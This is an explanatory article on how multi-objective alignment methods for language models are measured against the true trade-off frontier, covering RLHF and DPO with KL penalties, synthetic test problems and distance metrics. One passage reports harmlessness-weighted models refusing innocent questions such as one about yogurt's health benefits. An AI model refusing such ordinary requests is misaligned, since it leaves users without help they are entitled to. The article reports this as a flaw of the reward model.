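# Measuring whether multi-objective alignment methods recover the true trade-off frontier

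## Trade-off frontiers and the methods that try to reach them

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model to serve several conflicting goals. For example, an assistant that explains everything thoroughly will sometimes explain something dangerous, while one that avoids every danger will refuse some innocent questions. No single model is best at both, so researchers look for a range of models, or one adjustable model, that covers the set of best available compromises, called the Pareto front or trade-off frontier. They judge methods by how close they come to this frontier, although nobody knows where it lies on real language tasks.

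Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a model whose prompt sets the weight on each, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

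### Objectives, policies and dominance

An objective is one of the goals in the trade-off. A reward function represents each objective by taking a prompt and a response and returning a score. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every complete response. A policy's reward vector lists its average score on each objective over many prompts and responses. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

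Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each scored on two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Answer A, a full explanation, scores (1, 0). Answer B, a refusal, scores (0, 1). Answer C, a vague and guarded explanation, scores (0.4, 0.4).

If a policy must always give the same answer, there are three possible policies. None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. C is less helpful than A but also less harmful, and it is more helpful than B but also more harmful. If the policy can choose at random, a fair coin flip between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. C is then no longer on the frontier, which becomes the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Changing the coin's bias reaches every point on that line.

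Whether C is a best compromise therefore depends on which policies are allowed. The true frontier is the set of reward vectors that no policy *in a stated class* can dominate. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) include this choice in their definitions, which let the class contain either random or deterministic policies. Researchers call a frontier non-convex if parts of it lie below the straight line joining two of its points, as C does when policies must be deterministic.

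*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adapts an example from White (1982) in which three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Choosing between the first two by coin flip yields (1.5, 1.5) on average, which beats the third on both objectives. If the agent acts repeatedly, it doesn't need to randomise, because alternating between the first two actions also beats always choosing the third, provided the discount factor is above 0.5. Roijers and colleagues also note that randomising is sometimes unacceptable, as when a policy decides a patient's treatment. A similar objection applies to a chatbot that chooses at random between full disclosure and refusal, since no user would receive the moderate answer that the average suggests.

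Language models normally sample their responses, which puts them in the class where C loses. Even if a model always picks the most probable token, and so gives each prompt one fixed answer, it can average (0.5, 0.5) by giving A-like answers to half of a set of similar prompts and B-like answers to the rest, because the reward vector averages over prompts too.

The extent of the trade-off frontier depends on how sharply the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward functions ranked a pair of responses in the same order, where chance agreement would be 50%. Harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of pairs, so a gain on one usually came with a loss on the other. Summary quality and faithfulness agreed on about 44%, and there was little trade-off between them.

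A method's recovered frontier is the set of undominated reward vectors among the policies it produced. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, call it the empirical front. Every method has one, however poor its models. A method that returned only the policies "always A" and "always C" would have a recovered frontier of two points, since neither dominates the other, but those points would not reveal that the coin flip exists.

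### From human comparisons to a trained model

The three-answer problem specifies the rewards, but on a real task someone has to obtain them, usually from preference data. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. With several objectives, they can judge each pair separately for each objective.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links such choices to scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On helpfulness, A leads C by 0.6, so the formula predicts that people pick A over C about 65% of the time. A leads B by 1, so it predicts that they pick A over B about 73% of the time. Researchers fit a neural network, called a reward model, by making the recorded choices as probable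 as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Pushed too hard, this degrades the text, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. The standard recipe therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a charge proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy (the starting model). The divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. Training maximises

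average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the price of straying. The best policy for this target has an exact form: π(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

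The penalty moves the optimal policy off the frontier. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and the reward averages the two objectives with equal weights, so that A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives A and B about 42% each and C about 16%. Its reward vector is roughly (0.484, 0.484), which is dominated by the coin flip between A and B. A method can therefore solve its training problem exactly and fall short of the frontier of unpenalised rewards.

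Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same penalised optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The remaining expression involves only the language model and its reference policy, so DPO can fit the language model directly to the human comparisons.

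### The families of methods

The most direct way to handle several objectives is linear scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. MORLHF does this with reinforcement learning on reward-model scores. MODPO (Zhou and colleagues) seeks the same optimum with a DPO-like loss that includes the other objectives as a fixed margin between the two responses. Both need a new training run for every weighting, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments eleven MORLHF runs took about 102 GPU hours. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by choosing a small portfolio of weightings, with a guarantee that at least one of the resulting models is nearly optimal for any other weighting.

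Constrained optimisation maximises one objective while holding the others above set thresholds. Someone who requires at least 0.3 on harmlessness and then maximises helpfulness gets C if the policy must always give the same answer. If the policy may randomise, they get a 70:30 lottery between A and B, worth (0.7, 0.3). Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a constrained method, MOPO, in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. It works from pairwise preferences, so its thresholds apply to the probability of winning a comparison rather than to a reward score. They object to weights because users can hardly say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Thresholds share this difficulty, since a badly chosen one can be impossible to meet or too lax to affect the result.

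Weight merging averages the parameters of models that were each trained on one objective. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) combines two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ into a third with parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, so the trade-off can be changed by adjusting w₁ and w₂, without further training. The working hypothesis is that the merged model scores at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the two original models' scores. Rame and colleagues expect this to hold only when the original models share a good pre-trained starting point, which keeps their parameters close together.

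Other methods combine models while they generate text. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents multi-objective decoding, which also starts with one model per objective. At each step it raises each model's probability for a candidate token to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product. All the models must run at every step. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines model merging with guided decoding, so these families overlap.

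A preference-conditioned model is a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores existing responses with reward models, writes the scores into the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce each response given its scores. A user's weights then become target scores in the prompt. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead conditions a small reward model on the trade-off and uses it to steer a frozen language model token by token. MAESTRO, the method behind the hunting example, puts percentages in the prompt and trains by reinforcement learning, concentrating on the weightings where the current model performs worst.

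### Why nobody knows the frontier of a real task

With three answers, we can list the policies and see which are undominated, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The exact penalised optimum depends on Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which Shi and colleagues consider nearly impossible to compute. Training produces a model without computing that sum, but it doesn't prove that no better model exists. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the exact optimum is generally unavailable in fine-tuning. In practice, they measure "near-optimal" against what the available training procedure can achieve.

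Rame and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. They define the frontier of a real application relative to a training procedure, because a better starting model, learning algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could raise every reward at once. They then compare merged models with MORLHF runs under the same procedure. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the MORLHF runs are a weak substitute for the frontier itself. Lee and colleagues treat MORLHF as the ideal for each weighting, yet report that their single model matches or exceeds it, which means that MORLHF did not reach the frontier in their experiments.

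The scores themselves may also be wrong. In experiments with HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that models weighted heavily towards harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but another harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. Even a perfectly computed frontier for the first reward model would therefore have included unwanted refusals.

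### Two causes of shortfall

A method may miss a point on the frontier because it cannot express that point. Suppose again that each policy must always give the same answer. Training on a weighted sum then cannot find C. With weights of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or B always outscores C, however long the training lasts. Merging can also miss points. Suppose a toy model has a single parameter and answers A at −1, C at 0 and B at +1. An equal merge of an A-model and a B-model always answers C, although a coin flip between A and B dominates C. For real models, Shi and colleagues show that the best policy for a given weighting need not be among the merged ones.

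A method can also miss a point it could have reached because training failed to find it. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of preference-conditioned model several times, changing only how often each weighting came up in training. Sampling mostly balanced weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the recovered frontier collapse for humour and helpfulness. Sampling extreme weightings more often restored the frontier, so the model had been able to express those trade-offs. Training on an average over weightings can easily cause such failures. If a difficult region comes up 10% of the time, a model that loses one point there and gains one point everywhere else still improves its average by 0.8.

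More training, or better-chosen training, can fix a failed search but cannot help a method that is unable to express the point. These two failures are hard to distinguish on a language task. Lee and colleagues split their model's possible shortfall into one part due to the KL penalty and another that combines the loss from sharing one model across all weightings, the limits of the policy class and the error of the optimiser. Reward scores alone are not enough to separate the three causes in the second part. On a problem small enough for the frontier to be computable, an experimenter can work out the best result the method could express and attribute any remaining gap to training.

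## Building test problems whose frontier is known

A test problem replaces human judgements with formulas. The experimenter chooses a set of prompts and how often each comes up, a set of possible responses, a reward function for each objective and a class of policies. These choices determine the true frontier before any training begins.

If a policy must give fixed answers and there are only a few prompts and responses, the experimenter can list every policy and discard the dominated ones. Qiu and colleagues give an example with one situation and five possible actions, worth (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). The action worth (0.8, 0.7) dominates the other four, so the frontier is a single point. The action worth (0.8, 0.2) ties with it on the first objective, so no action is strictly better on both. Qiu and colleagues call such a policy weakly Pareto optimal.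 A program that discards a point only when another is strictly better on every objective would wrongly keep (0.8, 0.2).

Listing every policy soon becomes impractical, since ten prompts with ten possible responses each allow ten billion fixed-answer policies. If policies may randomise, linear programming (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) avoids the list. A policy is then a table of probabilities π(y|x), with only 100 entries in the ten-by-ten problem, and its average score on each objective is a weighted sum of those entries. A standard solver can maximise the average of one reward while keeping the average of the other above a threshold, and repeating this for a range of thresholds traces the frontier. To remove weakly optimal points, the experimenter runs the solver again at each threshold, holding the first average at the maximum just found and maximising the other.

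Qiu and colleagues prove that the reward vectors randomised policies can reach form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, with a fixed-answer policy at each corner. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry to calculate a policy's exact distance from the frontier in tasks with several steps. When the responses form a continuum, calculus replaces both listing and linear programming.

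### Forerunners in optimisation

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by repeated variation and selection, built such problems long before anyone aligned language models. In *Comparison of multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, Zitzler, Deb and Thiele (2000) used six test functions, each with one feature known to make the search difficult. The suite is now called ZDT, after their initials.

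In the first function, ZDT1, a solution is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, with two costs to minimise:

f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = g × (1 − √(f₁/g)), where g = 1 + 9 × (the average of x₂, …, xₙ).

Lowering g always lowers f₂ without changing f₁. The smallest possible g is 1, which requires x₂, …, xₙ to be zero, so the frontier is the curve f₂ = 1 − √f₁. Here, x₁ sets the position along the frontier, and x₂, …, xₙ set the distance from it.

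Small changes to the formula produce other difficulties. ZDT2 replaces the square root with a square, so the frontier becomes f₂ = 1 − f₁² and bows inward. ZDT3 adds a sine wave that breaks the frontier into separate pieces. ZDT4 gives g many local minima where a search can get stuck. Zitzler and colleagues isolated the difficulties, hoping to learn which techniques suit which problems. The results also showed a general ranking of the algorithms, which they had not expected.

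The later DTLZ suite, named after Deb, Thiele, Laumanns and Zitzler, extends the idea to any number of objectives. BoTorch, an optimisation library from Meta, includes it in its benchmark problems. The technical report *TR CEC2017 MaOO Competition* describes 15 further functions, classified by the shape of the frontier (linear, concave or disconnected, for example) and by other difficulties, such as objectives on very different scales.

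In these suites, a solution is a list of numbers with an exact score on each objective, whereas a language model's reward vector is an average over prompts and random responses. Allowing randomness changes the shape of frontiers like ZDT2's, where lower scores are better. The solution halfway along that frontier scores (0.5, 0.75), but a coin flip between its two ends, (0, 1) and (1, 0), averages (0.5, 0.5). A problem built to have an inward-bowing frontier therefore loses that shape if solutions can be random.

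### Set A: a frontier that bows outward

Agnihotri and colleagues built two test problems for alignment, called Set A and Set B, and used them to compare constrained optimisation with versions of DPO. In both, the prompt x and the response y are single numbers from 0 to 1, and every prompt in that range is equally likely. The rewards in Set A are

r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y².

The frontier follows from these formulas with a little calculus. For any prompt, r₂ falls as y rises. The slope of r₁ is 1/(2√y) − 1, so r₁ rises until y = 1/4 and then falls. Raising y beyond 1/4 lowers both rewards, so y = 1/4 dominates every larger answer. Between 0 and 1/4, a larger y raises r₁ but lowers r₂, so none of these answers dominates another. The undominated answers are therefore exactly those from 0 to 1/4.

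If we set aside the terms in x and write s for √y, the rewards become s − s² and −s⁴, with s running from 0 to 1/2. Along this frontier, r₂ falls by 4s³/(1 − 2s) units per unit gained in r₁. This rate rises from zero without limit as s approaches 1/2, so the frontier bows outward, and randomising between two points on it does worse than a suitable fixed answer. For example, a coin flip between y = 0 and y = 1/4 averages (0.125, −0.031), while the fixed answer y = 0.021 gives the same r₁ with an r₂ of only −0.0005.

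The prompt adds eˣ to r₁ and −sin x to r₂, regardless of the response. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 shifts the curve 1.718 to the right and 0.841 down without changing its shape, so a policy can ignore the prompt and still be optimal. Averaged over all prompts, the frontier has the same shape and runs from (1.718, −0.460) to (1.968, −0.522). Giving different answers to different prompts cannot improve on it, because the average of different points on an outward-bowing curve lies inside the curve.

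This shape is convenient for linear scalarisation. With weight w on r₁ and 1 − w on r₂, the best answer satisfies w/(1 − w) = 4s³/(1 − 2s), so each point between the two ends is the unique optimum for one weighting. However, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points. A weight of just 0.1 on r₁ achieves nearly three-quarters of the available gain in r₁, so trying weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would leave most of the frontier's width between the first two points.

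Set A is harder for methods that learn from comparisons because r₂ changes by only 0.0625 across the whole frontier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a simulated annotator judging r₂ would prefer y = 0 to y = 1/4 51.6% of the time, so a method needs many comparisons even to detect the trade-off.

If a method applies the same threshold to every prompt, the prompt also matters more than the shape of the frontier suggests. Suppose the method requires r₂ to be at least −sin 1, about −0.841. This allows y = 1/4 at every prompt up to about x = 0.89 but only y = 0 at x = 1, so the resulting policy varies its answer across prompts for no benefit.

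### Set B: a frontier that depends on randomising

Set B has the rewards

r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y)),

where log is the natural logarithm. At every prompt, a larger y raises r₁ and lowers r₂. No fixed answer dominates another, and the whole range from 0 to 1 is undominated.

These answers form a curve that bows inward. At x = 0 the rewards are y² and −log(1 + y), so raising y slightly from 0 lowers r₂ noticeably but barely raises r₁. A coin flip between y = 0 and y = 1 averages (0.5, −0.347). The fixed answer with the same r₁, y = 0.707, has an r₂ of −0.535, so the coin flip dominates it.

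The same happens at every prompt and for every answer strictly between 0 and 1. Compared with y = 0, the answer y = 1 raises r₁ by 1 + 2x and lowers r₂ by log 2, about 0.693. For any y in between, a policy that answers 1 with probability p = log₂(1 + y) and 0 otherwise lowers r₂ by an average of p log 2 = log(1 + y), the same as always answering y. It raises r₁ by an average of p(1 + 2x), while always answering y raises it by y² + 2xy. Since p > y > y² between 0 and 1, the mixture always has the higher average r₁.

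The frontier at a given prompt is the straight line between the reward vectors of y = 0 and y = 1 if policies may randomise, and the inward curve if they must give a fixed answer. The three-answer problem has the same pattern, but its only compromise is the guarded explanation, whereas here there is a continuum of compromises.

The inward bend also depends on how the experimenter scales the rewards. At x = 0, replacing r₁ with its square root, which is y, and r₂ with 1 − exp(−r₂), which is −y, makes the curve a straight line, so mixing no longer brings any advantage. Neither replacement changes how either reward ranks the fixed answers. A frontier plotted in win probabilities, which Agnihotri and colleagues use for their thresholds, can therefore bend differently from one plotted in rewards.

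### One prompt or the average over prompts

So far we have discussed Set B one prompt at a time, which is how some researchers define the frontier. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for example, gives each prompt its own front, made up of the acceptable samples whose rewards are Pareto optimal for that prompt. Researchers comparing alignment methods more often average each reward over many prompts, then check which policies dominate others. The two approaches give frontiers of the same shape on Set A but not on Set B.

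On Set B, switching from y = 0 to y = 1 always costs 0.693 in r₂, but the gain in r₁ rises from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1. A policy that can afford only a limited number of switches should make them at the highest values of x. Answering y = 1 when x exceeds 0.5 and y = 0 otherwise gives averages of 1.583 and 0.040. Several other policies have the same average r₂, and all of them earn less r₁:

| Policy on Set B | Average r₁ | Average r₂ |
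|---|---|---|
| y = 0.414 at every prompt | 0.919 | 0.040 |
| y = 1 when x is below 0.5, otherwise y = 0 | 1.083 | 0.040 |
| a fair coin flip between y = 0 and y = 1 at every prompt | 1.333 | 0.040 |
| y = 1 when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, otherwise y = 0 | 1.333 | 0.040 |
| y = 1 when x is above 0.5, otherwise y = 0 | 1.583 | 0.040 |

A policy must be optimal at every prompt to be optimal on average, but that isn't enough. It must also trade the rewards at the same rate everywhere. The policy that answers y = 1 below 0.5 isn't dominated at any single prompt, even by a randomised policy, but its average falls 0.5 short of the best r₁. This is because it accepts a loss of 0.693 for gains of less than 2 while passing up gains of more than 2.

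Weights enforce a common rate. To maximise the average of w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, a policy can maximise it at each prompt separately. On Set B this sum curves upward in y, so its maximum lies at y = 0 or y = 1, and y = 1 is better when w(1 + 2x) exceeds (1 − w) log 2. The optimal policy therefore always switches at some cut-off in x. If p is the share of prompts above the cut-off, the average rewards are

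r₁ = 1/3 + 3p − p² and r₂ = 0.386 − 0.693p.

As p goes from 0 to 1, these formulas trace the whole averaged frontier, from (0.333, 0.386) to (2.333, −0.307), and it bows outward.

The shape of Set B's averaged frontier thus depends on the policy class. If a policy must give the same fixed answer to every prompt, the frontier bows inward, and a weighted sum can find only its two ends. If the policy may randomise but must use the same probabilities for every prompt, the frontier is a straight line, and a weighted sum either picks an end or leaves every point tied. If the policy may vary its answer with the prompt, the frontier bows outward, and a weighted sum can find every point. Set B is therefore a hard test for linear scalarisation only if the experimenter restricts the policies or examines one prompt at a time.

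Even for the outward curve, the weights have to be chosen well. At every prompt, y = 0 when w is below 0.188 and y = 1 when w is above 0.409. The eleven weights 0, 0.1, …, 1 therefore give only five different policies, three of them between the ends of the curve.

Constrained methods that set a threshold for each prompt can miss the averaged frontier. The constrained baseline that Agnihotri and colleagues apply to Sets A and B maximises r₁ at each prompt while keeping r₂ there above a threshold b. On Set B with b = 0, the solution is y = x, which gives an average r₁ of 1.333 and an average r₂ of 0. The averaged frontier reaches an r₁ of 1.695 at the same average r₂. The baseline still solves its own problem exactly, and it guarantees every user a minimum r₂, which no cut-off policy with the same average does. The method that Agnihotri and colleagues propose sets its thresholds on averages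 over prompts, so the two constrained methods target different frontiers.

It is also a mistake to pool the reward vectors from all prompts and treat the undominated ones as the frontier. On Set B both rewards rise with x, so every point on the pooled frontier would come from the prompt x = 1. A policy determines the responses but not the prompts, so a reward vector at one prompt cannot dominate a reward vector at another.

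### Why a continuum of prompts fills the gaps

In the table, answering y = 1 for prompts between 0.25 and 0.75 gives exactly the same averages as the coin flip, although it involves no chance. A general theorem explains why such a match always exists.

Each set of prompts can be assigned a vector whose entries are the total r₁ gained and the total r₂ lost by answering y = 1 on those prompts, weighted by their probability. Lyapunov's convexity theorem states that if no single prompt has positive probability, a property called atomless, the attainable vectors form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two attainable vectors is also attainable. The theorem applies to Set B because each individual number between 0 and 1 has probability zero.

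According to Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Dvoretzky and colleagues used the theorem to show that, in one-step problems with finitely many actions, a policy without randomness can match the average rewards of any random policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the result to tasks with many steps. So forbidding randomness on an atomless problem doesn't change the averaged frontier, provided a policy can vary its answers freely from prompt to prompt.

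With finitely many prompts, the frontier has gaps. If Set B is restricted to two equally common prompts, 0 and 1, and two answers, 0 and 1, there are four fixed-answer policies. Answering 0 to both prompts scores (0.5, 0.347), and answering 1 to both scores (2.5, −0.347). Answering 1 only to prompt 1 scores (2, 0), which dominates the score of (1, 0) from answering 1 only to prompt 0. The frontier without randomness is therefore three isolated points, and randomising adds the line segments that join them.

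These gaps shrink as the number of prompts grows. With 1,000 prompts, changing one answer in Set B moves the average r₂ by only 0.0007. A test on many varied prompts therefore has a nearly convex averaged frontier even if the model never randomises. To get an inward-bowing frontier, an experimenter has to use few prompts or restrict how answers depend on them. The theorem also does not cover whether a particular neural network can represent the necessary rule. The best policies on Set B jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-off, which is harder for a small, smooth network to represent than the constant answers that suffice on Set A.

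### The exact frontier under a KL penalty

The frontiers of Sets A and B leave out the KL penalty that most alignment methods include. When the responses form a short list, the experimenter can allow for it exactly. The formula for the optimal policy under a single reward still holds when a weighted sum of rewards, written w·r, takes that reward's place. With τ as the price of straying, it gives

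π_w(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(w·r(x, y)/τ) / Z_w(x).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets such a policy as a generalised Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that practitioners only approximate this optimum when they train a large language model, often with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). On a test problem, Z_w(x) is a sum over a few responses, so a computer can evaluate the formula directly. Sets A and B need a one-dimensional integral instead, which is almost as easy to compute.

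The formula also provides a measure of training error. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short derivation for a general reward, which here is w·r. Solving the formula for the reward, as DPO does, and substituting the result into the penalised score of any policy q leaves

τ log Z_w − τ × KL(q ‖ π_w).

The first term is the same for all policies, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π_w. So each weighting has exactly one optimum, and a policy's shortfall on its training objective equals τ times its divergence from that optimum. An experimenter can therefore tell how well training worked without running another method for comparison.

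The two-prompt version of Set B shows how the penalty moves the frontier. The reference policy gives both answers probability 1/2, and the weights are 0.3 on r₁ and 0.7 on r₂. Without a penalty, the best policy answers 1 only at x = 1 and scores (2, 0). With τ = 0.1, the best policy answers 1 with probability 0.136 at x = 0 and 0.984 at x = 1. It scores (2.044, −0.042), and its r₁ is 0.016 below the unpenalised frontier at the same r₂. With τ = 1, the probabilities become 0.454 and 0.602, the score becomes (1.630, −0.019), and the gap in r₁ grows to 0.398.

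The penalty also shortens the frontier at both ends. With τ = 1, moving all the weight from r₂ to r₁ takes the optimal policy from (1.167, 0.116) to (2.294, −0.237), whereas the unpenalised frontier runs from (0.5, 0.347) to (2.5, −0.347). To test the training alone, the experimenter therefore needs the penalised frontier for the same τ and reference policy.

The penalty makes linear scalarisation easier in one respect. On the two-prompt problem, it gives each of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, …, 1 its own optimal policy, and a small change in the weights moves the policy only slightly. Without the penalty, the same weights produce only three different policies, because the optimum jumps from corner to corner.

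Agnihotri and colleagues use a small penalised problem in a proof about weight merging. It has three responses and three objectives, and each response earns 1 on its own objective and 0 on the others. The reference policy is uniform, τ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The formula gives the responses probabilities of about 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, which are also the three average rewards. The response whose objective has zero weight still appears 23% of the time, because a penalty this large outweighs differences in reward of less than 1.

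Whether a given τ is large depends on the scale of the rewards. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the rewards and the penalty by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Suppose all the weight is on r₁, τ is 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform. The formula then makes the best answer about 12 times as likely as y = 0 on Set A, and about 10¹³ times as likely on Set B at x = 1. The same τ therefore keeps the policy close to the reference on Set A but has almost no effect on Set B.

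The choice of reference policy can remove part of the frontier. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the formula also gives it zero probability, however high its reward. In the two-prompt problem, a reference that never answers 1 at x = 1 limits every penalised policy to an average r₁ of 1, although the rewards allow 2.5.

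## Measuring how close a method comes

A method usually produces a set of reward vectors, and two sets can be hard to rank because one may lie closer to the true frontier while the other covers more of it. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, note that researchers most often score each set separately on several aspects of its quality.

These scores can disagree even on a very small problem. Suppose the true frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as in the three-answer problem when policies may randomise. Method M returns the two ends of the line, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Method N returns (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9). Both of M's points are optimal, but neither is a compromise between the objectives. N includes a compromise, (0.45, 0.45), but all its points fall short of the frontier. M's points dominate N's two end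 points but not (0.45, 0.45), so neither set is better in every respect.

### Distances from a known frontier

Generational distance (GD) is the average distance from each recovered point to the nearest point on the true frontier. For a recovered set S and a frontier F,

GD = (1/|S|) × Σ_{s in S} min_{f in F} ‖s − f‖,

where |S| is the number of points in S and ‖s − f‖ is the straight-line distance between s and f. M scores 0. Each of N's points is 0.1/√2 from the line, so N scores 0.071.

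GD measures how close the points are to the frontier. *pymoo* (2020), which describes a Python optimisation library, notes that GD does not show whether the points are well spread. For example, a method that returned only (1, 0) would also score 0.

Papers also use different formulas under the same name. *Some Network Optimization Models under Diverse Uncertain Environments* (2021) gives the original formula from the 1990s, which divides the square root of the sum of squared distances by the number of points. With that formula, N scores 0.041, and 300 points at the same distance from the frontier would score 0.004, so a method could improve its score by returning more points of the same quality. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, later papers have often used the plain average.

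Inverted generational distance (IGD) starts from the frontier instead. It takes a finite sample R of frontier points and averages the distance from each to the nearest recovered point:

IGD = (1/|R|) × Σ_{r in R} min_{s in S} ‖r − s‖.

A method's score now worsens if it leaves any stretch of the frontier uncovered. Suppose R consists of the two ends and the midpoint. M matches the ends exactly but is 0.707 from the midpoint, so it scores 0.236. N is 0.1 from each end and 0.071 from the midpoint, which gives it a better score of 0.090.

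The result depends on the sample. If R contains only the two ends, M scores 0 and N scores 0.1. With a very fine, evenly spaced sample, M scores 0.354 and N scores 0.170.

IGD can also give a better policy a worse (higher) score. With the three-point sample, a method that returns only (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.548. A method that returns only (0.7, 0.3), which dominates that point and lies on the frontier, scores 0.566. Raising the first objective from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the point closer to (1, 0) but takes it further from (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), because straight-line distance penalizes exceeding a reference point as much as falling short of it. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) attributes the problem to this lack of monotonicity and fixes it by changing the distance.

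Hisao Ishibuchi and co-workers had proposed such a change in 2015, called IGD+. It replaces ‖r − s‖ with

d⁺(r, s) = √( Σ_k max(r_k − s_k, 0)² ),

where k runs over the objectives, so only shortfalls count. The point (0.7, 0.3) now scores 0.400 and (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.467, which is the right order. M's score falls to 0.167, because (1, 0) trails the midpoint on only one objective, and N's stays at 0.090.

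The additive epsilon indicator measures the worst case instead of an average. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of every recovered point, would make the set match or beat each frontier point on all objectives:

ε = max_{r in R} min_{s in S} max_k (r_k − s_k).

Over the whole line, M scores 0.5, because anyone who wants (0.5, 0.5) must give up 0.5 on one objective. N scores 0.275. Its worst case is the frontier point (0.725, 0.275), where (0.9, 0) and (0.45, 0.45) each fall 0.275 short on one objective. The three-point sample omits this point, so N scores only 0.1 on it.

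All these metrics need the true frontier. When it is unavailable, researchers often pool the solutions from all the methods they compare and use the undominated ones as the reference set. *HEMO* (2026), on combinatorial optimisation, and *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) both do this. Pooling M and N gives the reference set (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). This set includes N's compromise even though it isn't optimal, so N's IGD falls from 0.090 to 0.067. If N were the only method, its IGD would be 0. A pooled reference set can therefore help to rank methods, but not to measure how far any of them is from the true frontier.

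### The gap as a linear program

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use a metric that scores one policy at a time and doesn't need a sample of the frontier. It starts from the frontier's corners v₁, …, v_m, which are the reward vectors of the undominated fixed-answer policies. For a policy with reward vector J, a solver finds the largest δ for which some mixture of the corners beats J by at least δ × R_i on every objective i. Here R_i is the difference between the highest and lowest values of objective i among the corners. The linear program is to

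maximise δ, subject to Σ_j α_j v_{j,i} ≥ J_i + δR_i for every i, with every α_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j α_j = 1.

The unknowns are δ and the mixing probabilities α_j. In the example, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both ranges are 1. The mixture that improves on (0.45, 0.45) by the most on both objectives is the fair coin flip, which scores (0.5, 0.5), so the gap is 0.05. N's other two points have the same gap, and M's points have a gap of 0. A gap of 0.05 means that a better policy could gain 5% of the frontier's range on every objective at once.

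Sheebaelhamd and colleagues allow mixtures because measuring the distance to the nearest corner would penalise policies that randomise correctly. The coin flip, for example, is on the frontier but differs from either corner by 0.5 on each objective.

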